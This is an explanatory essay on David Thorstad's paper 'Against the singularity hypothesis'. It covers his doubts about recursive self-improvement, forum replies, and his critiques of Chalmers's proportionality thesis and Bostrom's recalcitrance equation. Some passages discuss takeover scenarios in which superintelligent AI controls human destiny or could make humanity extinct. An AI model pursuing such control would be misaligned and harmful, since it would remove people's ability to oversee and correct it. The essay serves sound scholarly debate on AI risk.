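# David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis": the paper, the blog series and the replies

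## What the singularity hypothesis claims and how Thorstad came to answer it, 1966 to 2024

The singularity hypothesis is the prediction that AI systems will become able to improve AI systems, and that the improved systems will then do the same. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, would quickly lead to machines orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has given good enough evidence for the growth rates this prediction needs. He gives five reasons to doubt them, then argues that two leading philosophical defences of the hypothesis, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, fail to overcome those doubts. The argument exists as a working paper of November 2022, a series of blog posts, and an article in the journal *Philosophical Studies*.

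Thorstad is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. He told Jacob Haimes, in the interview *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that he came to the field mostly through a 2020 postdoc at Oxford that included work on longtermism. Longtermism is roughly the view that the best thing people can do is often whatever is best for the very long-term future.

### Good's argument and Thorstad's definition

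The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known form of the hypothesis in 1966. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", with human intelligence left far behind.

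The steps before the explosion are hard to fault, but they don't show that an explosion would follow. Suppose each machine designs a better successor but the gain halves every time, so that intelligence goes from 1 unit to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875. The machines keep improving forever but never reach 2. Or suppose each generation is twice as intelligent as the one before but takes twice as long to build. Intelligence then rises at a constant rate. An explosion depends on how large the gains are and how fast they come. Good's passage gives no figures for either, and Thorstad's dispute with the hypothesis is almost entirely about what those figures would be.

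Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, defended a version of the singularity hypothesis in 1985, and Vernor Vinge (1993) and Ray Kurzweil (2005) brought it to the general public. Chalmers wrote a long philosophical defence in 2010, which led to a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. In a report that appeared in 2012, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence complained of a tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research". By then the hypothesis had also begun to matter outside universities. Thorstad says it helped move charitable money away from global health and towards the prevention of human extinction.

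People have used the word "singularity" to mean several different things, so Thorstad starts by defining it. He borrows the structure of his definition from a 2012 volume edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues. A singularity hypothesis consists of a quantity, a claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will cause a discontinuity in human history.

Thorstad's version of the hypothesis concerns the general intelligence of artificial agents. He sets aside economic versions as weaker claims that deserve serious consideration of their own. For the sake of argument, he also grants two claims that earlier critics had refused to grant, that general intelligence is a coherent idea that applies to machines and that the general intelligence of AI "may meaningfully approach human intelligence". Hubert Dreyfus and J. R. Lucas, among others, had disputed the second claim,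 denying that machines would get anywhere near the human level. Thorstad regards such objections as controversial, since many AI researchers reject them, and he wants an argument that works even if the researchers are right. The paper has aged well partly because the impressive abilities of AI in 2026 don't by themselves contradict any of its premises.

Thorstad does not settle how to measure intelligence. In a footnote, he suggests the computer scientist François Chollet's proposal, which defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, but he leaves readers free to prefer another. The choice matters because "a thousand times more intelligent" makes sense only on a scale with a true zero and equal units, and IQ is not such a scale. Thorstad does not press this point for most of the paper, but he reserves the right to ask for clarification when the claimed multiples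 become very large.

The discontinuity is a point after which artificial agents firmly control human destiny. In a good outcome, machines become capable enough to upload every living person as a digital simulation. They could also become able to make humanity extinct, impotent or irrelevant at will. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two advocates of the hypothesis, put the minimum intelligence required at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad judges the hypothesis against targets of this size.

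### Kinds of growth

Whether growth is accelerating depends on how one measures its rate. The absolute rate is the amount added in each period, so going from 1 to 2 is the same growth as going from 2 to 3. The relative rate is the percentage added, so going from 1 to 2 is the same growth as going from 2 to 4. Economists and most other people mean the relative rate when they talk about growth rates. Thorstad distinguishes five shapes of growth, and the following made-up series, each starting from 1, show how they differ.

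| Kind of growth | Values over equal periods | Amount added per period | Percentage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1, 1.7, 2.1, 2.4, 2.6 | Falls | Falls |
| Linear | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Constant | Falls |
| Exponential | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Rises | Constant |
| Hyperbolic | 1, 1.25, 1.67, 2.5, 5, then infinity | Rises | Rises |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 10 | 1, 3.1, 6.4, 8.8, 9.7 | Rises, then falls | Falls |

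Exponential growth is the contested case, because it accelerates on the absolute measure but not on the relative one. Thorstad adds that it is often too slow for an explosion. At 2% a year, a thousandfold rise in intelligence takes almost 350 years. With a doubling every two years, it takes about 20 years, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. The first figure supports his point well, but the second is less convincing, because most people would see a thousandfold rise in machine intelligence within 20 years as a break in history.

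Most advocates have had faster growth in mind. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the quantity. If I is intelligence, I₀ its starting level and k a constant, then dI/dt = kI², and the solution, I₀/(1 − kI₀t), becomes infinite at the finite time 1/(kI₀). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Bostrom uses a variant of this curve in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad notes that even these numbers may be too conservative to represent Bostrom's view, because Bostrom also takes seriously a "fast" takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days.

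Some growth falls between the two curves. If the percentage growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, from 10% to 20% to 30%, the quantity grows faster than exponentially but is finite at every date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls this class of growth neglected. He also finds that growth towards a vertical asymptote is harder to achieve than recent economics-inspired models suggest. An advocate of the singularity hypothesis could therefore drop the claim that growth becomes infinite and still have accelerating growth in the strict sense.

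Thorstad is not entirely consistent about what kind of growth the hypothesis requires. In the article he sums it up as predicting "prolonged exponential or even hyperbolic growth", so exponential growth would qualify. He was stricter in May 2024, in the comments under Riley Harris's *Summary* (2024), a digest of the paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. There he wrote that it is important not to treat exponential growth as accelerating growth, because its relative rate is constant. He also distinguished accelerating growth, where the rate keeps rising, from accelerated growth, where the rate has jumped to a higher level and may stay there. On the looser reading, an advocate has to show only that intelligence would keep doubling at a steady rate for long enough, while the stricter reading requires the doublings to come faster and faster.

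### Why the growth has to last

Thorstad insists on the condition "long enough", and he illustrates it with world population. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and models with exponential or even hyperbolic growth fit much of the century. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published such a model in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", the date on which their curve reached infinity. The population has not followed that curve. The 2019 United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. That would be less than seven times the 1900 figure, an increase of less than one order of magnitude.

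Population is only one case, and rapid growth sometimes lasts longer. The number of transistors on leading chips, another of Thorstad's examples, doubled about every two years for half a century. The population example therefore gives no strong reason to expect growth in AI to flatten at any particular point. But it does show that a good fit to past data doesn't settle whether growth will continue, and Thorstad needs little more than that if the burden of proof lies with the advocates. He writes that they must argue that high growth rates will continue "as intelligence grows by many orders of magnitude", which is a much stronger claim than that growth is fast now.

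A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum challenged this condition in the comments under another digest of the paper, Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* (2024). The reader pointed out that the word "sustained" is missing from the definition in Thorstad's introduction and appears only later. The reader asked whether it meant five years or a hundred, and could not see why a singularity should need "more than a few days of an intelligence explosion". Thorstad answered that the requirement comes from the discontinuity claim. He said that accelerating growth that soon stops would produce something like the rise in population from 1800 to 2000, which was a remarkable change but nothing like falling past the event horizon of a black hole. He added that an advocate could avoid the requirement only by positing one or a few sudden leaps to superintelligence. He thinks that position is harder to defend, and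 it gives up the appeal to recursive self-improvement that was supposed to support the hypothesis.

The critic was not satisfied, and argued that the discontinuity comes when humans are no longer the smartest agents in the world and no longer control their own fate, and that what follows is almost entirely unforeseeable. The exchange ends with the critic asking where Thorstad would place the event horizon on a curve that crosses the human level.

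Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "sustained". A hyperbolic curve can pass through three orders of magnitude in days, so the word has to refer to the amount of growth, not its duration. On that reading, a few days could be enough for Thorstad too, if they included enough doublings. He and the critic still disagree about how far machines must surpass people to cause a break in human history. Thorstad takes his answer from the hypothesis's defenders, which is fair to them. But this leaves a wide range between the AI he grants, which approaches human intelligence, and the AI he doubts, which exceeds it a hundred or a thousand times. The critic is worried about AI within that range, and an argument against runaway growth over many orders of magnitude does not address that worry.

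### From working paper to journal article

*Against the singularity hypothesis* first appeared publicly as working paper 19-2022 in the Global Priorities Institute's series (Thorstad 2022). *Philosophical Studies* accepted the article on 16 March 2024, published it online on 10 May, and placed it in volume 182, dated 2025, so some people cite it as a 2024 paper and others as a 2025 one.

The blog came in between. Thorstad writes it for and about effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. He first called it *Ineffective Altruism*, then renamed it *Reflective Altruism* when he found the original title harsher than he had intended. *Blog update* (2023), posted that May, describes a series on the singularity paper that was still only planned. The series, which shares the paper's title, had three parts when Kruus wrote his digest and six by the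 end of 2024. The first part introduces the hypothesis, the second and third give the five reasons for doubt, the fourth and fifth deal with Chalmers and Bostrom, and the last draws lessons. The posts differ from the paper in more than length. One commenter under Kruus's digest objected to a claim in the second post, arguing that improvement can accelerate even while each doubling gets harder, and added that the paper avoids this mistake.

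Thorstad made the paper's wording more cautious between 2022 and 2024. The growth assumptions behind the hypothesis are described as "implausible" in the working paper's abstract, "scientifically implausible" in the version on the institute's web page, and "undersupported" in the journal. Thorstad had thought it appropriate to place "very low credence" in the hypothesis until its advocates met their burden of evidence, but he dropped the "very" from the article. He had also written that the hypothesis's falsity "should be uncontroversial", and in the article he adds that others may disagree. In a new passage he explains that his reasons for doubt do not show that the hypothesis is physically impossible, but are meant to put the burden on those who believe it.

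One revision strengthens the paper's claim. In 2022 Thorstad called the case for the hypothesis "surprisingly thin", which describes only its support. In 2024 he wrote that "the balance of evidence tells the other way", which means the hypothesis is probably false. The revisions are therefore not a retreat to agnosticism. In a forum comment prompted by a different paper, Thorstad said he keeps his own probabilities out of his academic writing because referees would make him remove them and because academic readers "very much dislike being told what to think". He may have softened the abstract more for his audience than because he changed his mind.

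The ending also changed, and the working paper's separate discussion of longtermism seems to have been cut. In that discussion, Thorstad lists estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe or outright extinction by 2100, including Toby Ord's ten percent and William MacAskill's three percent. He says that these estimates lack a firm scientific basis insofar as they depend on an intelligence explosion. He also proposes a general strategy of challenging longtermism's empirical claims and leaving its ethics alone. The journal abstract lists "philosophical and policy implications" among the paper's topics instead of longtermism, but the published introduction still mentions that the singularity hypothesis helped direct money to longtermist causes.

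## Five reasons to doubt runaway growth, 2022 to 2024

### The burden of proof

Thorstad begins with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means improbable before considering the arguments for the claim. He thinks the growth predicted by the singularity hypothesis is extraordinary in this sense, so it is not enough to show that such growth is physically possible or that current evidence fails to rule it out. In the blog post *Epistemics* (2023), he applies the same rule to expectations of very fast growth in gross world product, the total output of the world economy.

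The rule follows from ordinary probability theory. Suppose a hypothesis starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, and someone finds evidence that is ten times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The odds rise to 1 to 100, so the hypothesis is still about 1% likely. If it had started at 1 to 4, the same evidence would have made it 71% likely. The result depends heavily on the starting odds, which Thorstad doesn't give.

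A commenter on Kruus's *Summary* disputed the low starting point by citing work on the long history of economic growth. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings may have taken millennia. In Roodman's preferred estimate, the percentage growth rate rises with output to the power of 0.55. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. In the model, output reaches infinity in a median year of 2047. The commenter argued that expecting this pattern roughly to continue isn't extraordinary, but admitted that the pattern concerns the economy and not intelligence.

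Roodman does not take the infinity literally, since it conflicts with the laws of physics. He suggests that output may rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the world system may collapse. The last two centuries also fit the pattern badly. US output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, without speeding up. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) likewise finds that growth per person in the leading economies has been constant for 150 years. World growth did accelerate over 10,000 years, so whether acceleration looks normal depends on how much history one includes.

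Jaime Sevilla, commenting under Harris's *Summary*, also appealed to economic history. Thorstad answered that his paper is not about economic growth, and that it is "deeply misleading" to call accelerating growth the historical norm. In his view, the economy has moved from slower to faster modes of growth, and none of those modes was itself accelerating. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, replied that this sounds very much like growth that has accelerated over time. Greenblatt seems right about the long run. Thorstad can still separate the two subjects, because a growing economy does not by itself make a thousandfold rise in machine intelligence likely. But the low prior then needs an argument, and in the paper that argument comes from the other four reasons, so the maxim should not count as additional evidence.

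In the same thread, the commenter RobertM asked what evidence, short of an actual explosion, would convince Thorstad. RobertM argued that people must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves, and that AI is already far better than people in narrow fields such as chess. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post mainly about longtermism, Thorstad (2025) asks for "extended and rigorous argument" for the strong claims he doubts, but doesn't specify what that argument would have to contain. He is more specific in his argument about computing power, the last of the five, where he asks for a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth.

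### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. Anglers catch the fish near the surface first, and each later catch takes longer. Research productivity, the progress made per unit of effort, likewise tends to fall as a field uses up its easier discoveries.

Thorstad takes his evidence from three industries. Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Julian Alston and colleagues (2000) found that developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%, so growth per research dollar roughly halved. For semiconductors, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found an eighteen-fold drop in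 research productivity between 1971 and 2014, or a halving about every ten years.

The drug figures are the most dramatic but probably the least useful, because stricter approval rules could also have made new drugs rarer. Semiconductors are much closer to AI, and the industry is behind Moore's law, the doubling of transistor numbers every two years. Research productivity fell, but the doublings continued because the industry increased its research effort about eighteen-fold. So the case shows that ideas became harder to find, and also that exponential growth can continue despite this for more than forty years if effort grows fast enough.

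Thorstad grants that AI researchers might escape part of the problem. Human scientists have to spend more and more time learning what earlier ones discovered, and machines are good at storing large amounts of knowledge. But he thinks the main difficulty lies in the research problems themselves. Any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries early, so the remaining ones are harder for people and machines alike. He adds that even a small decline becomes large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement. If research productivity fell by 10% per cycle, after fifty cycles it would be about a two-hundredth of its starting level.

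Growth in research effort compounds too. An 11% increase per cycle would fully offset that decline, and effort could grow much faster if each generation of AI supplied more and better researchers. Thorstad says in a footnote that diminishing research productivity is a claim about what fixed inputs produce, not about the inputs that AI would provide. That is correct, but the calculation also needs the growth in those inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, includes the growing difficulty of ideas in its model and derives the condition under which feedback outruns it. Thorstad told Sevilla that diminishing returns are "of course" not a decisive obstacle, since one can always assume stronger growth to compensate, and that he was asking for a good argument for the stronger assumption.

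### Bottlenecks

Suppose a job has ten steps that each take an hour, and a machine does nine of them s times faster. The job then takes 1 + 9/s hours. When s is 10, the job is 5.3 times faster, and when s is 100, it is 9.2 times faster. Even if the nine steps take no time, the last one still takes an hour, so the job never becomes more than ten times faster. Thorstad takes this example from Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019). A job can become a thousand times faster only if the steps that nobody can speed up take no more than a thousandth of the original time.

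Thorstad looks for such steps in software and hardware. He notes that computer scientists have long worked on search algorithms and neural networks, and that there is little left to gain if these are already near their best achievable performance, but he gives no evidence that they are. His hardware examples are more persuasive. Better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and equipment, and generate and distribute large amounts of energy, and he finds it implausible that all of this could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

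Thorstad writes in one passage that a remaining bottleneck would slow self-improvement, and in his summary that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. The example supports only the weaker claim. A theorem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* helps to separate the two. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if the rounds of improvement take a finite total time and their gains add up to infinity. If every round includes a step with a fixed minimum length, such as a month-long training run, growth can't reach infinity by any finite date, however large the gains are. It can still be very fast, since intelligence that doubled every month would increase about a thousandfold in ten months.

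Critics have mostly replied that a scarce input can be replaced with a more plentiful one. calebp, a commenter on Harris's *Summary*, argued that computing power, data and algorithms are not independent bottlenecks. If data runs short, developers can design algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. If algorithms stop improving, developers can use more data and computing power. RobertM thought the bottleneck argument "proves too much", because bottlenecks did not prevent AI from becoming superhuman at chess and other tasks.

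How well one input can replace another is an empirical question, and economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, adding more of one input while the other stays fixed eventually achieves almost nothing, but at 1 or more there is no such ceiling. The ten-step job has an elasticity of one half. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concerns this elasticity for computing power and research labour. Sceptics expect it to be low because researchers eventually have to test their ideas in experiments that use a lot of computing power. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might then spend most of their time waiting. Several of calebp's substitutions consist of using more computing power, so they help little if computing power has run out.

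### Physical limits

Thorstad expects finite resources and the laws of physics to limit any route to better AI, and he again uses the chip industry as his example. Packing more transistors into the same area has greatly increased the energy circuits need, and too much energy makes them overheat. New semiconductor factories cost billions of dollars. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, so small that quantum effects start to cause problems. He reports that many forecasters expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s and that most of the others thought it had already ended.

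Thorstad's sources on the end of Moore's law date from 2011 to 2020, and his own figures don't fit well with an early end. He reports that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. That is 25 doublings in 50 years, the pace of Moore's law. Forecasts that it will end within this decade still have three years left to come true.

The computing power used to train AI models has in any case grown much faster than Moore's law. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a June 2024 estimate by Robi Rahman and David Owen of the research institute Epoch AI that it has been doubling roughly every six months for notable models. At that rate it grows sixteenfold in two years, while the number of transistors on a chip doubles. The remaining factor of eight has to come from other sources, such as more chips, better chip designs and longer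 training runs. The end of Moore's law would therefore remove only a modest part of the growth in training, although an estimate from 2024 can't establish that the pace has held through 2026.

This moves the constraint from transistors to money, electricity and places to build, which may not help an advocate of the singularity hypothesis much. If higher spending alone had to supply that factor of eight every two years, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about 33 trillion dollars in ten years. Public opposition is another possible constraint. In June 2026 *The Economist* said in a headline that a backlash against data centres in America was putting the AI boom at risk.

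One reader under Kruus's *Summary* asked whether Thorstad meant that energy use had risen faster than computation, which the reader thought was false. A chip can draw more power than its predecessor and still use less energy for each calculation. A reply cited the problem of removing heat and a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that even human-level AI would need a revolution in energy. The argument is therefore best read as being about total energy demand. Physical limits will certainly end the growth at some point, but Thorstad's conclusion depends on whether that happens before or after a thousandfold rise in intelligence, and he does not estimate this.

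### Computing power and performance

The speed and memory of computers have grown exponentially for decades. If intelligence rose in proportion to speed and memory, it would grow exponentially too as long as that trend continued. Thorstad argues that intelligence rises more slowly than they do. His main evidence is a study of five fields by Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected historical records of performance and computing power and fitted a straight line between performance and the logarithm of computing power. The slope is the improvement associated with a tenfold increase in computing power.

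| Field | Measure of performance | Change with ten times the computing power | Data points | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | Up 242 points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | Up 246 points | 104 | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Average temperature error | Down 0.33°F | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | Up 6.7 points | 5 | 87% |
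| Offshore oil exploration by BP | Share of successful wells | Up 43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

In each field, steady gains required computing power to multiply again and again. There are good technical reasons for this. If a chess player has ten possible moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. A weather model that doubles its resolution in all three dimensions needs eight times as much computation. The evidence is thinner for protein folding and oil. Thompson and colleagues could extract computing figures from only five of about 200 protein-folding papers. They had planned to study four oil companies but kept only BP, because two of the others had too few data points and they did not trust the data for the third.

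Three of the five measures have limits that rule out sustained exponential growth. A protein score cannot exceed 100, a company cannot succeed in more than 100% of its wells, and a temperature error cannot fall below zero. Progress on these measures must eventually flatten, even if the systems behind them keep becoming more capable.

Elo ratings have no ceiling, but their scale is logarithmic. A player rated D points above another is expected to score 10^(D/400) points for every point the weaker player scores, with a draw counting as half a point each. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2019. This growth is linear in Elo but exponential in the scoring ratio, which rose by about 24% a year. So the linear rise in Elo doesn't show that ability grew linearly. It doesn't show that ability grew exponentially either, since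 there is no particular reason to call a program four times as intelligent because it outscores its opponent four to one. The shape of the curve depends on the choice of scale, and neither side has justified one.

Thorstad's second argument uses the transistor figures. The rise from 3,500 to 114 billion is about 33-million-fold, so if intelligence were proportional to hardware capacity, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years, which he thinks many readers will find implausible. He reasonably argues that anyone who accepts it has to explain what "intelligence" means, and why multiplying it should bring a proportional gain in the ability to design AI, or the godlike powers that advocates expect from superintelligence.

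Thorstad then writes that if intelligence grows sublinearly (less than proportionally) with computing capacity, exponential growth in intelligence would need faster-than-exponential growth in capacity. This is true if intelligence follows the logarithm of capacity, but not for every sublinear relation. If intelligence is the square root of capacity, for example, and capacity quadruples every year, then intelligence doubles every year, which is still exponential growth. The chess scoring ratio behaves similarly, rising roughly with the 0.6 power of computing capacity. Thorstad is still right about hyperbolic growth, because no sublinear relation can turn exponential growth in capacity into hyperbolic growth in intelligence.

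Thorstad invited readers who think the five measures are poor proxies for intelligence to supply others that show consistent exponential growth, and said that nobody had yet supplied a plausible one. One candidate now is the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

Computing power also may not be the right input to study. Recursive self-improvement would work through better designs as well as more hardware. Thompson and colleagues mention a finding that a modern chess program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, several years before the supercomputer Deep Blue beat him. Algorithms and computing power improved over the same decades, so a line fitted to computing power alone is likely to overstate its effect by including some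 of the gains from better algorithms.

More computing power can also run more AI researchers at once. This point came up in a forum discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), which Tom Davidson co-wrote in reply to critics of the singularity hypothesis. A commenter objected that AI models need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy, so doubling it should not count as doubling the research effort. Davidson's co-author answered that copies of an AI researcher would work on many tasks in parallel rather than all trying to do one task more accurately. The commenter expected a company staffed by copies of one mind to share the same blind spots, and doubted that five copies of a chatbot would produce ideas five times as good. Thorstad's performance data can't settle this, because they measure how well one system does one task rather than how much research many systems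 can do together.

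## Thorstad's answers to Chalmers and Bostrom, and what he concludes about AI risk

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Good's argument leaves open how much each generation of machines would improve on the one before. Chalmers tries to answer this in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes human-level AI, AI+ (more intelligent than any person) and AI++ (as far beyond people as people are beyond mice). He expects human-level AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within further decades, unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it.

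The last step depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and after 49 such generations intelligence passes 100 times the human level. If instead each gain is half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the human level.

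Chalmers calls diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. He answers that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next increase larger than 10%. He gives the example of Alan Turing, saying that a relatively small gap in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

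Thorstad makes two objections to this example. The first is that it describes a single moment at the very start of computing, when researchers had made hardly any of the easy discoveries. A sceptic can accept that proportionality held then and still expect it to fail long before AI++. The second is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Thorstad thinks that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers could drop intelligence and talk only about design ability, but it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, and Turing's achievements suggest that he was far better at design than an average person.

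Both objections seem right. Chalmers doesn't quantify Turing's advantage or the resulting improvement in machines, so the example can't show that the two were proportionate.

Thorstad leaves out some of what Chalmers offers in support. When he quotes the thesis, he replaces the words "or increases of a certain sort" with an ellipsis. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one class of systems, and only for a limited number of generations, such as 100. That is much easier to believe than a claim about all possible systems, but the Turing example still supports the thesis for at most one of those generations.

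Chalmers also argues that there is plenty of room above the human level, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper limit. He adds that designers can improve a system by "hill-leaping" (spotting a promising design some distance away and going straight to it) as well as by small steps. These arguments are about how far intelligence could rise and give little reason to expect any particular speed.

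Thorstad's more important omission is Chalmers's argument about speed. Even with diminishing returns, Chalmers says, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, also titled *The Singularity*, he imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, a speed-up of about 158 million times. Thinking that fast would not have produced the project's uranium and plutonium in a second, so Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks applies here too. But a much smaller speed-up could still matter a great deal, and Thorstad's two objections don't address it.

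In the same reply, Chalmers reports a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, who could teach better ones still, so there should be a teaching explosion. Chalmers answers that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. An advocate who says that designing AI is different has to show that it is. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his arguments "may turn largely on those issues". Thorstad's paper does focus on that thesis. Thorstad's and Chalmers's conclusions are also closer than they first seem, since Chalmers claims only that there is a prima facie case for an explosion and that people should take it seriously.

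### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, offers a more detailed account, based on the equation

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. Bostrom calls the equation merely qualitative until someone specifies how to measure these quantities.

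The effort comes partly from people and partly from the system itself. Bostrom calls the point at which the system starts to contribute more than everyone else the crossover. A product can be very useful to its makers and still be far from this point. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the hypothetical example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast.

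Bostrom's example of explosive growth starts with a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months under constant outside effort. A steady doubling means each unit of capacity takes less effort than the last, so recalcitrance falls as 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence. He then supposes the system adds effort equal to its own intelligence. At the crossover, the system's effort equals the outside effort.

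Let x be the system's intelligence as a multiple of its level at the crossover, and t the number of months since then. The equation becomes dx/dt = cx(1 + x), where c = ln 2/18 is the growth rate that gives a doubling every 18 months. Inside the brackets, the 1 stands for outside effort and the x for the system's own. The solution is

x = 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18)).

After 7.5 months the numerator is about 1.33 and the denominator about 0.67, so intelligence has doubled. The next three doublings take 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. At 18 months the denominator is zero and intelligence is infinite. With outside effort alone, intelligence would only have doubled by then.

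The result depends heavily on the assumption that recalcitrance falls. The table below shows what happens under other assumptions about recalcitrance if all the effort comes from the system and is proportional to its intelligence. Intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of one unit a year.

| Recalcitrance | Rate of change | Years for the first three doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
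| Falls as 1/I | I² | 0.50, 0.25, 0.13 | Hyperbolic |
| Constant | I | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | Exponential |
| Rises as √I | √I | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 | Slower than exponential |
| Rises as I | 1 | 1, 2, 4 | Linear |

Any steady rise in recalcitrance therefore makes growth slower than exponential, unless effort rises faster than intelligence. Bostrom similarly writes that a fast takeoff is possible with moderately rising recalcitrance if optimization power grows quickly enough. More money and computers could supply that extra effort, at least for a while.

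Bostrom says that his examples, including the 18-month curve, are "intended for illustration only" and that the feedback would tend to make the takeoff faster. But he concludes that a fast or medium takeoff, lasting anything from minutes to years, is more likely than a slow one. The curve can support that conclusion only if its assumptions are realistic.

### Thorstad's objections to Bostrom

Thorstad accepts three of Bostrom's scenarios as plausible but thinks Bostrom draws too strong a conclusion from them. In one, engineers create the first working emulation of a human brain and then improve it quickly by simplifying its neurons or scanning more talented people. Thorstad expects such improvements to run out, and Bostrom himself says that progress may become harder again once engineers have made the obvious improvements.

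Another scenario concerns content, or what a system knows. Bostrom imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but fast enough to master the Library of Congress within weeks. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has advanced us only to a limited degree. This is a little unfair, because no individual has read it all, and Bostrom claims only that the machine would become at least weakly superintelligent. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* raised a better objection by asking why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Developers have since trained language models on vast amounts of internet text well before human level, so much of the gain from reading came early.

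The third scenario is better hardware. Bostrom says that a project running on a personal computer could expand by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. Thorstad repeats his earlier doubts about computing power and the future of Moore's law. Bostrom also allows that the first human-level AI may need expensive supercomputers, whose number nobody can increase cheaply, and this looks closer to how AI has developed.

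Thorstad thinks two further suggestions only restate the hope for an explosion. One is that a single missing software insight could take AI from below the human level to far above it. Bostrom gives no evidence that such an insight exists. The other is a shift between two ways of processing information. Thorstad describes this as AI turning its general reasoning towards its own improvement. In Bostrom's example, however, a general reasoning component improves unnoticed while a specialized component still gives better answers. Once the general component overtakes the specialized one, the whole system's performance suddenly starts to rise. This could explain why progress takes people by surprise, but the system then improves no faster than its general component was already improving.

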